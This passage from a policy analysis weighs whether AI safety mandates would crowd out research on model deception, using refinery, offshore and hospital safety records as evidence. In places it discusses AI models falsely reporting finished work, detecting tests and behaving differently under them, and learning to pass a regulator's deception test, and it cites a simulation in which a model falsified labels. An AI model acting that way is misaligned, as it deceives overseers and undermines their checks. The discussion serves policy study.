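The bloggers Scott Alexander and Rohit Krishnan disagree about how heavy the burden is now. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander (2025) estimates the cost of rules that would make the largest AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company, which pays higher salaries, might spend $25 million on the same work. Alexander expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure.

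People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. Alexander adds perhaps another 1 percent for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on the location of chips. If America can train a model ten times larger than China's best, rules on this scale would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

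Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, replies that the calculation works only if safety staff can do their job without slowing anyone else down, which is not true of any organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the strain the department puts on the business is far greater than that. Krishnan also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would welcome more compliance, and expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 11 September attacks.

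Alexander answered that the tenfold increase already covered this friction, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but still argued that friction limits how fast a company can move, which a percentage of its budget doesn't capture. Neither has strong evidence. Alexander's multiplier comes from conversations with unnamed employees, and Krishnan doesn't measure the strain that Facebook's lawyers cause.

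Their dispute is about national competition, and Alexander sets aside concerns such as bias and intellectual property, so content duties would need a separate estimate. But the figures may help explain why people can disagree so sharply about displacement. One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, nearly 17 times Alexander's estimate of Apollo's yearly budget. Few people would notice if that money came out of the training budget, but taking it from the budget for safety research might leave very little research.

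Krishnan's point about friction also matters more within a small group. If the same three people must approve every change to a model's post-training, a deadline for a content rule could hold up a deception experiment for weeks, although almost no cost would appear in the accounts. Krishnan would rather people argued about particular rules and the reasons for them, and does not conclude that all safety rules are bad.

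### Three ways to write a rule

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work that each rule regulates. A technology-based rule prescribes what the company must install or do. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them and, usually, follow the plan.

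The table applies each type to content and to deception. The crisis-line rule comes from Coglianese and Crum; the others are hypothetical.

| Type of rule | Content rule | Deception rule | Surface compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | When a user asks how to self-harm, the chatbot must give the number of a crisis line | The company must run a specified activation probe on every new model | The number appears beneath a harmful answer; the probe runs, but nobody follows up its alarms |
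| Performance-based | At most 1 in 1,000 test requests for weapons advice from teenage accounts may succeed | The model may falsely report finished work in at most 1 in 1,000 test tasks | The company trains the model on questions like those in the test |
| Management-based | The company must identify how its chatbot could harm teenagers, then choose controls and monitor them | The company must set out how its models could deceive it, how it would find out and what it would do | A consultant writes a plausible plan that the engineers never read |

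Technology-based rules work best when companies are similar and their methods change slowly. Compliance is easy to check, and the crisis-line rule makes sense because the danger is specific and people broadly agree on the response. Requiring a probe by law would be riskier, because researchers might find a better method within a year while companies still had to run the old one.

A prescribed tool can also divert attention from the source of a problem. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms required to buy pollution-control equipment may rely on it and neglect changes that would let them use fewer polluting chemicals. An AI company could make the same mistake by using a probe to catch a model's false reports without asking why training had rewarded them.

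Performance-based rules leave room for better methods, but a regulator has to be able to measure the result. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the official test and exceeded them on the road. The company evaded the limits for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. The law already banned the "defeat devices" that made this possible, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), which compares the scandal to schools teaching to the test.

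A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen needed engineers to make its cars behave differently under test. A limit on measured deception might therefore reward the company whose model was best at recognising the regulator's questions. Content tests have this problem too, but a regulator can also sample real conversations and look for weapons advice in them. Deception is harder to find this way, because a false report of finished work looks like a true one until someone checks the work.

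That leaves management-based rules, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend where companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure results. Coglianese and Crum think AI fits this description. They compare a management duty to a dog's leash, which, unlike a fixed guardrail, allows movement as long as someone holds the other end. One danger they consider is an AI system that defies the goals of both its developer and the regulator. A management duty can cover such a fault before anyone knows what form it will take, because the company has to keep looking for new risks.

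But a company can treat planning as a formality, and Coglianese and Crum warn that without audits some will "go through the motions". The early record of American food regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer review, supports the warning. Food companies had to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set limits and keep records. Inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it. Meat plants had inspectors on site all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

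An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a plan for finding deception. It would need staff who could tell a serious search from a superficial one, and it would be competing with AI companies to hire them. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

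The wording also affects whether companies look for problems at all. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. Its expected gain is

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected result becomes

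$100,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

and the firm does better by not looking. A law that told AI companies to fix any deception they found, but didn't require them to search for it, could have this effect. The cost of retraining a model and delaying its release might be far more than $2 million. Even with a duty to search, a company would have a reason to keep quiet about faults that an inspector was unlikely to find. Coglianese and Lazer therefore want regulators to be able to see how a company did its planning, and they mention protection for whistleblowers as one way to help.

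Legislators can combine the three types. American meat regulators added limits on E. coli and salmonella to their planning rules, and Coglianese and Crum would allow a crisis-line requirement within a broader management duty. A duty to search for deception, backed by inspectors who could run their own surprise tests, seems more promising than any fixed probe or pass mark.

### Where the three views part

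Three groups disagree about whether safety capacity is fixed: those who expect duties to displace deeper research, those who expect duties to add capacity, and those who think the wording of the duties decides which happens. Capacity is nearly fixed in the months after a law passes, because a company can't quickly find experienced engineers or build another data centre. It can grow over several years if executives fund it and the right people want the jobs. Evidence of displacement from the first six months would therefore be a poor guide to the fifth year. A fair test would compare the number of people studying deception, and their computing time, at companies that a duty covers and at similar companies that it doesn't.

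The capacity argument also depends on skills transferring, so that moderation engineers can use their classifiers and logs to find deception. Critics suspect that years of closing tickets teach people to stop asking questions. The wording of a duty could matter here too, because identifying new hazards gives people practice at investigation that installing a required filter does not. Researchers could test whether the skills transfer with the audits in which one team plants a fault in a model and another looks for it. They could give the same altered model to experienced moderation engineers and to equally skilled product engineers, and compare how often each group finds the fault.

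People also disagree about whether training toward a measured target distorts the result, which could happen even at a company with unlimited staff. If engineers train a model until it passes a regulator's deception test, it may become more honest, or it may only learn how to pass the test. Those who think duties add capacity can reply that an imperfect measurement is better than none. That is true if the company also keeps some tests out of training and doesn't treat a good score on the regulator's test as proof of honesty.

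The scope of the duty may matter most. A law about harmful outputs can lead to work on deception only indirectly, through shared staff and tools, whereas a law that listed deception of developers among the risks to investigate would require that work directly. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that AI rules often don't match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that legislators who ignore what compliance can achieve risk producing "window dressing". They also find that proposals to fix everything at once ignore conflicts between goals, so broader coverage is not a complete answer. For instance, a duty to delete teenagers' conversations quickly would protect their privacy but could destroy the logs an investigator needs to trace a model's false report.

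## Evidence from process safety: refineries, oil rigs and aircraft

Oil companies have long had to prevent both injuries such as falls and cuts, which happen often enough for managers to count, and major explosions, which a refinery may go decades without. Engineers call the prevention of rare, large accidents process safety. If work on frequent harms tends to displace work on rare ones, it should have done so in this industry, and investigators have studied several of its disasters closely enough to check whether it did.

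### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in a 2007 report. For more than three hours the crew pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet while the control system showed 7.9, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The liquid overflowed, the relief valves opened, and it ran into a drum whose tall chimney had no flare to burn off what came out. It shot from the chimney and turned to vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or around temporary trailers, and injured 180. BP had placed the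 nearest trailer 121 feet from the drum.

Staff had already reported that the gauge was faulty. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could read. The same chimney had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. The company recorded five as environmental releases and investigated at most two as safety problems.

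Yet the refinery looked safe by the usual measure, the rate of recordable injuries. Its rate was a third of the industry average, although several workers had died there in the year before the explosion. In July 2004 the site's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that the rate was the "best ever". But the number of times hazardous material escaped from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage the refinery. In the site's bonus scheme, costs counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and for 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate.

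One change to the bonuses resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work. In 2003, managers stopped counting on-time completion of process-safety tasks, such as fixes recommended after an incident, toward bonuses. The share completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to the change. Budgets were also under pressure in those years, so the change may not explain the whole fall.

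After the explosion, BP appointed an outside panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. BP's audits focused on whether legally required management systems existed, and apparently did not check whether they worked. The panel also found that head office had imposed so many well-meant initiatives on the refineries that "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety.

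The CSB found a similar habit among staff at Texas City, who recorded safety steps as done when nobody had taken them. Someone had approved the position of the trailers without significant analysis of the hazard. Reviewers had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible, and an outdated start-up procedure was marked as up to date. This surface compliance affected the documents that should have prevented the explosion.

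### What an injury rate can measure

The measure that reassured BP has a legal origin. American record-keeping rules define a recordable injury, roughly, as one that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. Companies turn the count into a rate per 200,000 hours, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, ask how much such a figure reveals. They treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny chance of injury and calculate which underlying rates could plausibly have produced the count. When injuries are rare, their formula for x injuries simplifies to

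x + z²/2 ± z√(x + z²/4)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a company with one injury in 200,000 hours, this gives

1 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(1 + 0.96) = 2.92 ± 2.74

The company would report a rate of 1.0, but its underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. If it had two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, managers might worry that the rate had doubled, although chance could easily explain the change.

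The first four rows of the table come from Hallowell and colleagues. The last row applies their formula to an imaginary site with 1,800 full-time workers, the number BP employed at Texas City.

| Injuries | Hours worked | Reported rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 0.55 to 7.29 |
| 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |
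| 18 | 3,600,000 | 1.0 | 0.63 to 1.58 |

The last interval is fairly narrow. At a refinery that size, a rate only a third of the industry average was probably not luck. Underreporting may explain part of it, since the site's own 2005 plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. But even if the rate was accurate, it showed only that the refinery was good at preventing ordinary injuries, and it gave very little information about gauges and relief valves.

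Managers who draw the wider conclusion often rely on the safety pyramid, the idea that minor injuries and deaths occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes. Hallowell and colleagues tested it on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the rate to chance. These results need some caution because the reported total of 3.26 trillion hours of work must be wrong. It would require more than 100 million full-time employees at the ten firms. Deaths are also so rare that ten firms' records could miss a real connection. The interval calculations do not depend on the data, so these problems do not affect them.

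Mining provides contrary evidence. SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites research by an American government institute which found, using a very large dataset, that traditional measures such as injury rates did predict later deaths. SHP still distrusts the rates, because companies misclassify injuries and leave some out. The two findings may be compatible, because the worst-run mines in an industry could well have more injuries of every kind, even though a change in one company's rate from year to year means almost nothing.

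A record with no accidents at all is even easier to misread. With x = 0, the formula gives a range from 0 to 3.84. Thirty years without a certain kind of disaster are therefore compatible with an underlying rate of

3.84 / 30 = 0.13 per year

or about one every eight years.

Researchers have since looked for better measures. According to Raheemy and colleagues, the rate of serious injuries and deaths in North American construction has stopped falling despite decades of spending on safety systems, and most researchers now think these events need to be managed separately. The studies they review trace most cases to work plans that were missing or that workers did not follow, and to missing or inadequate controls on the hazard itself. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes checking whether hazards with enough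 energy to kill someone have proper controls, which a company can do without waiting for an accident.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening and the explosion killed 11 people.

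President Obama's national commission reported in 2011 that the crew had misread a crucial test. They had lowered the pressure inside the well to check whether the cement at the bottom was holding back oil and gas. The pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing back, a sign that something was leaking in, but the crew accepted a harmless explanation and moved on to the next job. Later that evening they missed another warning, when the pressure rose while the pumps were running steadily.

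In 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, judged by its injury statistics. The statistics may have been accurate. They counted injuries across the whole company, so they could still be excellent after one disaster.

The commission's account gives little reason to think that injury prevention distracted the crew from their instruments. They had run the test and were looking at the result, but they had no clear procedure for interpreting it. Federal rules at the time neither required the test nor defined a passing result, so more compliance work of the right kind might have helped.

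### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) gives the immediate cause as leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, had led the official review of the accident. In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the deeper causes organisational and managerial.

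The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Haddon-Cave review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It was finished 18 months before the fire and missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Instead, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a matter of ticking boxes. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* adds that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

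The safety case was itself meant to be the investigation, which weakens what at first looks like the best example of compliance replacing investigation. It cost money and took four years, and the review called the result virtually worthless as a safety tool. But without the requirement, the same people, with the same confidence in the aircraft, would probably not have carried out a better search on their own. Their complacency came before the paperwork and helps explain why it was so bad. The finished document may then have reinforced their confidence, though it is hard to tell by how much.

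### The rules that BP broke

The inquiries offer at least as much evidence that there was too little compliance. After the Texas City explosion, the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, found 301 wilful violations at the refinery, and BP paid a $21 million fine. Many concerned a process-safety rule, in force since 1992, that requires companies to work out how their plants could release dangerous chemicals and to maintain the equipment. BP had never completed a study of the unit's relief valves that the rule had required for years. The Baker Panel found that the five refineries also did not always meet BP's own process-safety standards on time.

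OSHA had done little to make BP comply. The CSB found that no American refinery had a planned federal inspection of the most thorough kind between 1995 and the explosion. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA proposed fines of $270,255 at Texas City and collected $77,860. Each of Britain's nine refineries received 80 to 150 days of planned inspection a year from a team that included engineers and specialists in human error.

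OSHA also targeted its inspections poorly. A programme described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* sent federal inspectors to workplaces with the highest injury rates, two to four times the national average. Texas City would not have been near the top of that list. CSB concluded that OSHA's focus on injury rates had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes. OSHA had already promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect, after an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people in 1989.

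The history of the chimney shows how much a specific rule can matter. In 1992 planners at Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, left replacing such chimneys out of their ten-year budget because they thought regulators were unlikely to require it. OSHA cited a similar chimney at the refinery as unsafe that year but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002 BP's engineers suggested connecting the chimney to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. A law requiring a flare might well have saved 15 lives.

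Cost-cutting was the other obvious cause. Maintenance spending at the refinery fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. BP then set a target of cutting costs by 25 percent in 1999, and another 25 percent target for 2005. The Baker Panel lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, but it thought the company had not always provided enough. The CSB, however, listed cost-cutting among the causes.

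CSB recommended more regulation of process safety. It asked OSHA to inspect the most dangerous plants thoroughly, train more inspectors and make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, staff changes and budget cuts. By 2025 CSB had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

### Do inspections and safety cases work?

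The best evidence that enforcement can make workplaces safer comes from California, where the state regulator picked some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

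This study used the sort of injury figures that Hallowell and colleagues criticise, but used them much better. A single firm's rate is mostly noise, but averaging over hundreds of firms removes much of it, and random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected firms were simply the safer ones. Injuries fell, which should not have happened if inspections had only produced paperwork. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that compliance work is mostly safety clutter.

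The study is much weaker evidence about displacement, because it measured the ordinary injuries that inspections aim to prevent. An inspected factory could have had fewer cuts and falls while neglecting a corroded pipe, and 409 workplaces are far too few to reveal a change in the rate of explosions. The absence of job losses counts against one version of the worry, that firms pay for compliance by cutting staff overall, but firms might still have moved staff from one safety task to another.

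The North Sea provides the nearest thing to a test for rare disasters. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the British oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that staff routinely failed to follow the permit system that should have prevented this, and that government inspections had been superficial. New regulations in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case and have a separate regulator accept it.

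No platform fire in British waters has come close to that scale since, and reported leaks of oil and gas have fallen from their level in the 1990s. The leaks are better evidence because they are frequent enough to count, whereas three decades without a disaster prove little by themselves, as the calculation above shows. Operators also changed their equipment after the disaster, and some would have done so without the new law. An accepted safety case did not guarantee a sound platform either. In an inspection campaign between 2004 and 2007, the regulator still found poorly maintained safety equipment on many installations.

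North Sea operators and the Nimrod programme both used safety cases, with apparently different results. One likely reason is that an offshore operator has to satisfy an outside agency that can reject its safety case, whereas the Ministry of Defence was in effect judging its own aircraft. People also expected platforms to be dangerous after Piper Alpha, while almost everyone involved with the Nimrod expected it to be safe.

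### Displacement or neglect

None of these cases clearly shows displacement in the strict sense. Texas City comes closest, because some of the effort spent watching people work there could surely have gone into checking gauges. In 2004, under a new programme to improve workers' behaviour, staff reported 48,000 safety observations, and nearly every employee received training. The refinery's process safety group, a manager and four coordinators, had to oversee 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant a year.

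But the law did not require that programme. BP's managers chose it, and they had a financial reason. In July 2004 they explained that, facing costly regulations, they would rely where possible on procedures and staff instead of buying new hardware, and they acknowledged that this could increase risk. CSB concluded that the resulting focus on obeying site rules let process safety deteriorate further. If BP had dropped the behaviour programme, however, the savings might have gone to profits. The budget cuts began years before the programme expanded and would have left the refinery in poor condition anyway.

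The strongest evidence that attention moved from rare dangers to common ones comes from OSHA. It had few inspectors trained to examine a refinery, and it chose which sites to inspect largely by injury rate. Even here, the cause was the choice of injury rate as the measure, since OSHA could have sent the same inspectors to different sites.

These disasters do support the argument about false assurance. BP's executives saw injury rates improve and thought that safety as a whole was improving. A law had defined those rates and required companies to record them. A legal duty to count one kind of harm can therefore weaken the search for another, even when the counting takes little time, because executives read too much into the count.

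### How far AI companies resemble refineries

An AI company's board could read too much into moderation figures, as BP's executives did into injury rates. Harmful requests are common, so a company can measure fairly precisely how well it blocks them, just as a large refinery can measure its rate of cuts and falls. Reports to senior leaders can also leave out bad news. BP's 2004 refining report to its chief executive praised improvements in safety but omitted the three deaths at Texas City. A summary for an AI company's directors could similarly combine content violations and falsified data labels into one reassuring total.

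The records themselves may be more useful than the totals. Staff at Texas City had logged several of the earlier releases as environmental events, and a process-safety engineer who read the logs would have seen a pattern. Moderation logs could be similarly useful to someone investigating deception by a model.

The comparison fails in other respects. Engineers knew how to make the Texas City chimney safe, and a regulator could have checked for a flare by looking. Nobody knows of an equivalent device for preventing deception by AI models, so legislators can't apply the simplest lesson of Texas City, which is to require the known remedy and enforce it. The lesson from Deepwater Horizon, that people need a clear procedure for interpreting a worrying test result, seems easier to apply. A company could decide before testing a model what result would delay its release.

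AI companies also have an advantage over refineries because they can repeat the same situation thousands of times and count the failures. Apollo Research ran its simulation 10,000 times and found falsified labels in 17 runs. By the formula above, that gives a rate between 0.11 and 0.27 percent for that model in that situation. An event that rare would be almost impossible to measure at an industrial site.

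However, a model that detects a test can behave differently during it, whereas the tower at Texas City would have filled the same way whether or not an inspector was watching.

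## Evidence from hospitals

Researchers have been able to test several mandates in hospitals, which treat so many seriously ill patients that a change in the death rate can show up within a few years. Refinery explosions are too rare for researchers to compare their frequency before and after a new rule. Researchers have also counted the hours that hospital staff spend proving the quality of care to outsiders, which gives some idea of how much skilled labour compliance work can take up.

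### The cost of proving quality

American hospitals report quality metrics, such as infection rates and deaths, to government agencies and rating organisations. Some of these metrics affect how much the government pays them. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (Saraswathula et al., 2023) found that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported 162 different metrics on adult inpatients in 2018. Preparing and reporting the data took 108,478 hours and cost about $5.04 million in staff time, plus $0.6 million in vendor fees. These totals exclude all work on improving care.

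The researchers used time-driven activity-based costing, which builds up a total from individual tasks. In the first half of 2019 they interviewed the staff involved about their work the year before. The method needs a list of the tasks behind each metric, the time each task took and the hourly cost of the person who did it. The total is then

cost = sum of (hours on each task × hourly cost of the person doing it)

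At Johns Hopkins this works out at an average of about $46 an hour. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, as American injury statistics assume, the hospital used

108,478 / 2,000 = 54 full-time posts

on reporting. Allowing for holidays and sick leave would raise the number to about 60. The estimate depends on how well people remembered their own working time, but it is in line with others. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites preliminary results from a survey of 20 American health systems, each of which used the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time employees on measurement.

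The cost of a metric depended heavily on where the data came from. Each total in the last column is the number of metrics multiplied by the cost per metric.

| Source of the data | Metrics | Yearly staff cost per metric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing claims | 96 | $37,554 | $3.6 million |
| Patient charts that staff read and summarise | 26 | $33,871 | $0.9 million |
| Automatic reports from electronic records | 4 | $1,902 | $0.008 million |

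Quality metrics based on claims were expensive to report, even though hospitals already file claims to get paid. According to Medical Economics' *Acute care hospitals spend billions on quality data reporting* (2023), the researchers suspect that the expense comes from recording accurately how ill each patient was. Regulators adjust many metrics for this, so a hospital that fails to record a patient's diabetes may look worse than it is. Hospitals therefore employ specialists to check and refine the codes on their claims. This work makes comparisons between hospitals fairer, but it can improve a hospital's score without changing anything for the patient.

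The $5.6 million was only about 0.2 percent of the hospital's $2.4 billion in yearly spending, but 54 people would make a very large department for investigating medical errors.

But the study can't show that Johns Hopkins would have had such a department without the metrics. The researchers asked staff what they had done, and nobody can tell from the answers what the hospital would otherwise have paid them to do. It might never have hired many of the coding specialists. The study also doesn't estimate the metrics' benefits. If an infection metric led nurses to the source of an outbreak, it could have saved far more work than it required. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess whether the metrics were worth their cost, according to RevCycleIntelligence's *Study: Hospital Spends $5M Per Year on Quality Reporting*.

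Displacement is more plausible when the people who record the data also treat patients. Zegers, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) studied such staff in Dutch hospitals in *Perceived Burden Due to Registrations for Quality Monitoring and Improvement in Hospitals*. Doctors and nurses spent 52.3 minutes a day on quality data, about 11 percent of an eight-hour shift, according to *Complex Governance Does Increase Both the Real and Perceived Registration Burden*, a commentary on the study. They considered only 36 percent of the measures useful for improving everyday care. The commentary cautions that less motivated staff may simply dislike the forms more.

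The most direct testimony comes from a survey of infection-control experts at 43 American hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Quantify Cost of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023) also covers this survey, whose lead author, Gregory Schrank, said that tracking the required metrics can take away from other important work on preventing infections. About 84 percent of respondents believed that hospitals and their staff intentionally manipulate the infection rates they publish. These are the opinions of people who bear the burden of reporting, and the article doesn't measure how much prevention work went undone. The respondents did support metrics on surgical infections and on bloodstream infections with resistant bacteria, and they directed most of their criticism at two others, one of which covered sepsis treatment.

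### Checklists by choice and by mandate

Surgical checklists allow a comparison between hospitals that volunteered for a precaution and hospitals under government pressure to adopt it. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, tried a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. During these stops, the team confirms aloud such things as the patient's identity, any allergies, whether antibiotics were given in the past hour, and whether all needles and sponges are accounted for. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

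*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or showed interest in it.

Ontario then announced that from July 2010 its hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but chance could explain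 both changes.

One explanation is surface compliance. Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of the checklist, and after June 2010 the reported rate across the province never fell below 98 percent. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Patients whose teams fully completed it were much less likely to die than patients before the change, while those whose teams only partly completed it did no better. But surgeons are more likely to skip steps when a patient is already dying, and Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference.

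The hospitals in the first study also had more help. Each had management support and a local project leader, who received information about where the hospital's care fell short. Staff adapted the checklist to their own routines and learned it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the researchers visited every site. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, so if training made the difference, it must have been because of its quality.

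The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Neither study had a control group, and staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since 61 percent of their procedures did not involve a hospital stay.

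The Ontario study does not rule out a modest benefit either. Its margin of error runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. If the small fall in the death rate was real and due to the checklist, it prevented

0.0006 × 106,370 ≈ 64 deaths

in three months. What the study does make very unlikely is that the mandate nearly halved deaths, as the original results had suggested. A legislator thinking of requiring a method for finding deception, on the strength of a trial run by its inventors, should probably expect a similar disappointment.

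### Two rules for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors often miss the first signs. In 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of undiagnosed sepsis, New York State required every acute-care hospital to adopt a protocol for recognising and treating it. Hospitals had to give patients antibiotics within three hours and, if their circulation was failing, fluids within six. They also had to train their staff and report their compliance and their patients' outcomes to the state.

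Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality*, examined about a million admissions in New York and in four states that had no such rule. They projected each group's earlier trend in deaths forward, to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and then compared the projections with the actual rates:

effect = (New York actual − New York expected) − (other states actual − other states expected)

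Subtracting the second bracket removes improvements that were happening everywhere. By the tenth quarter after the rule took effect, the result was −3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.0 to −5.4. That would mean about one life saved for every 31 patients with sepsis.

The raw difference is smaller. The death rate fell by 4.3 percentage points in New York, from 26.3 to 22.0 percent, and by 2.9 points in the other states, a difference of 1.4 points. The larger estimate applies only to the last quarter, adjusts for differences between patients, and assumes that the earlier trends would have continued.

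Critics feared that doctors under pressure to act quickly would overuse antibiotics and invasive procedures. Infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, fell in New York relative to the other states. The use of central lines, tubes that run into a large vein, rose. But Kahn and colleagues looked only at patients with sepsis. Their data would not show whether nurses who hurried to those patients left someone with a stroke waiting, so the study leaves open whether the rule displaced other care.

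In October 2015 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, introduced its own sepsis measure, SEP-1. Hospitals had to report how often they carried out a fixed set of steps, including antibiotics, fluids and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covered 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Lactate testing rose from 55 percent of patients in late 2013 to 77 percent in late 2017, with a jump when the measure took effect. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3 percent before the measure and 20.4 percent after.

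| | New York's rule | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
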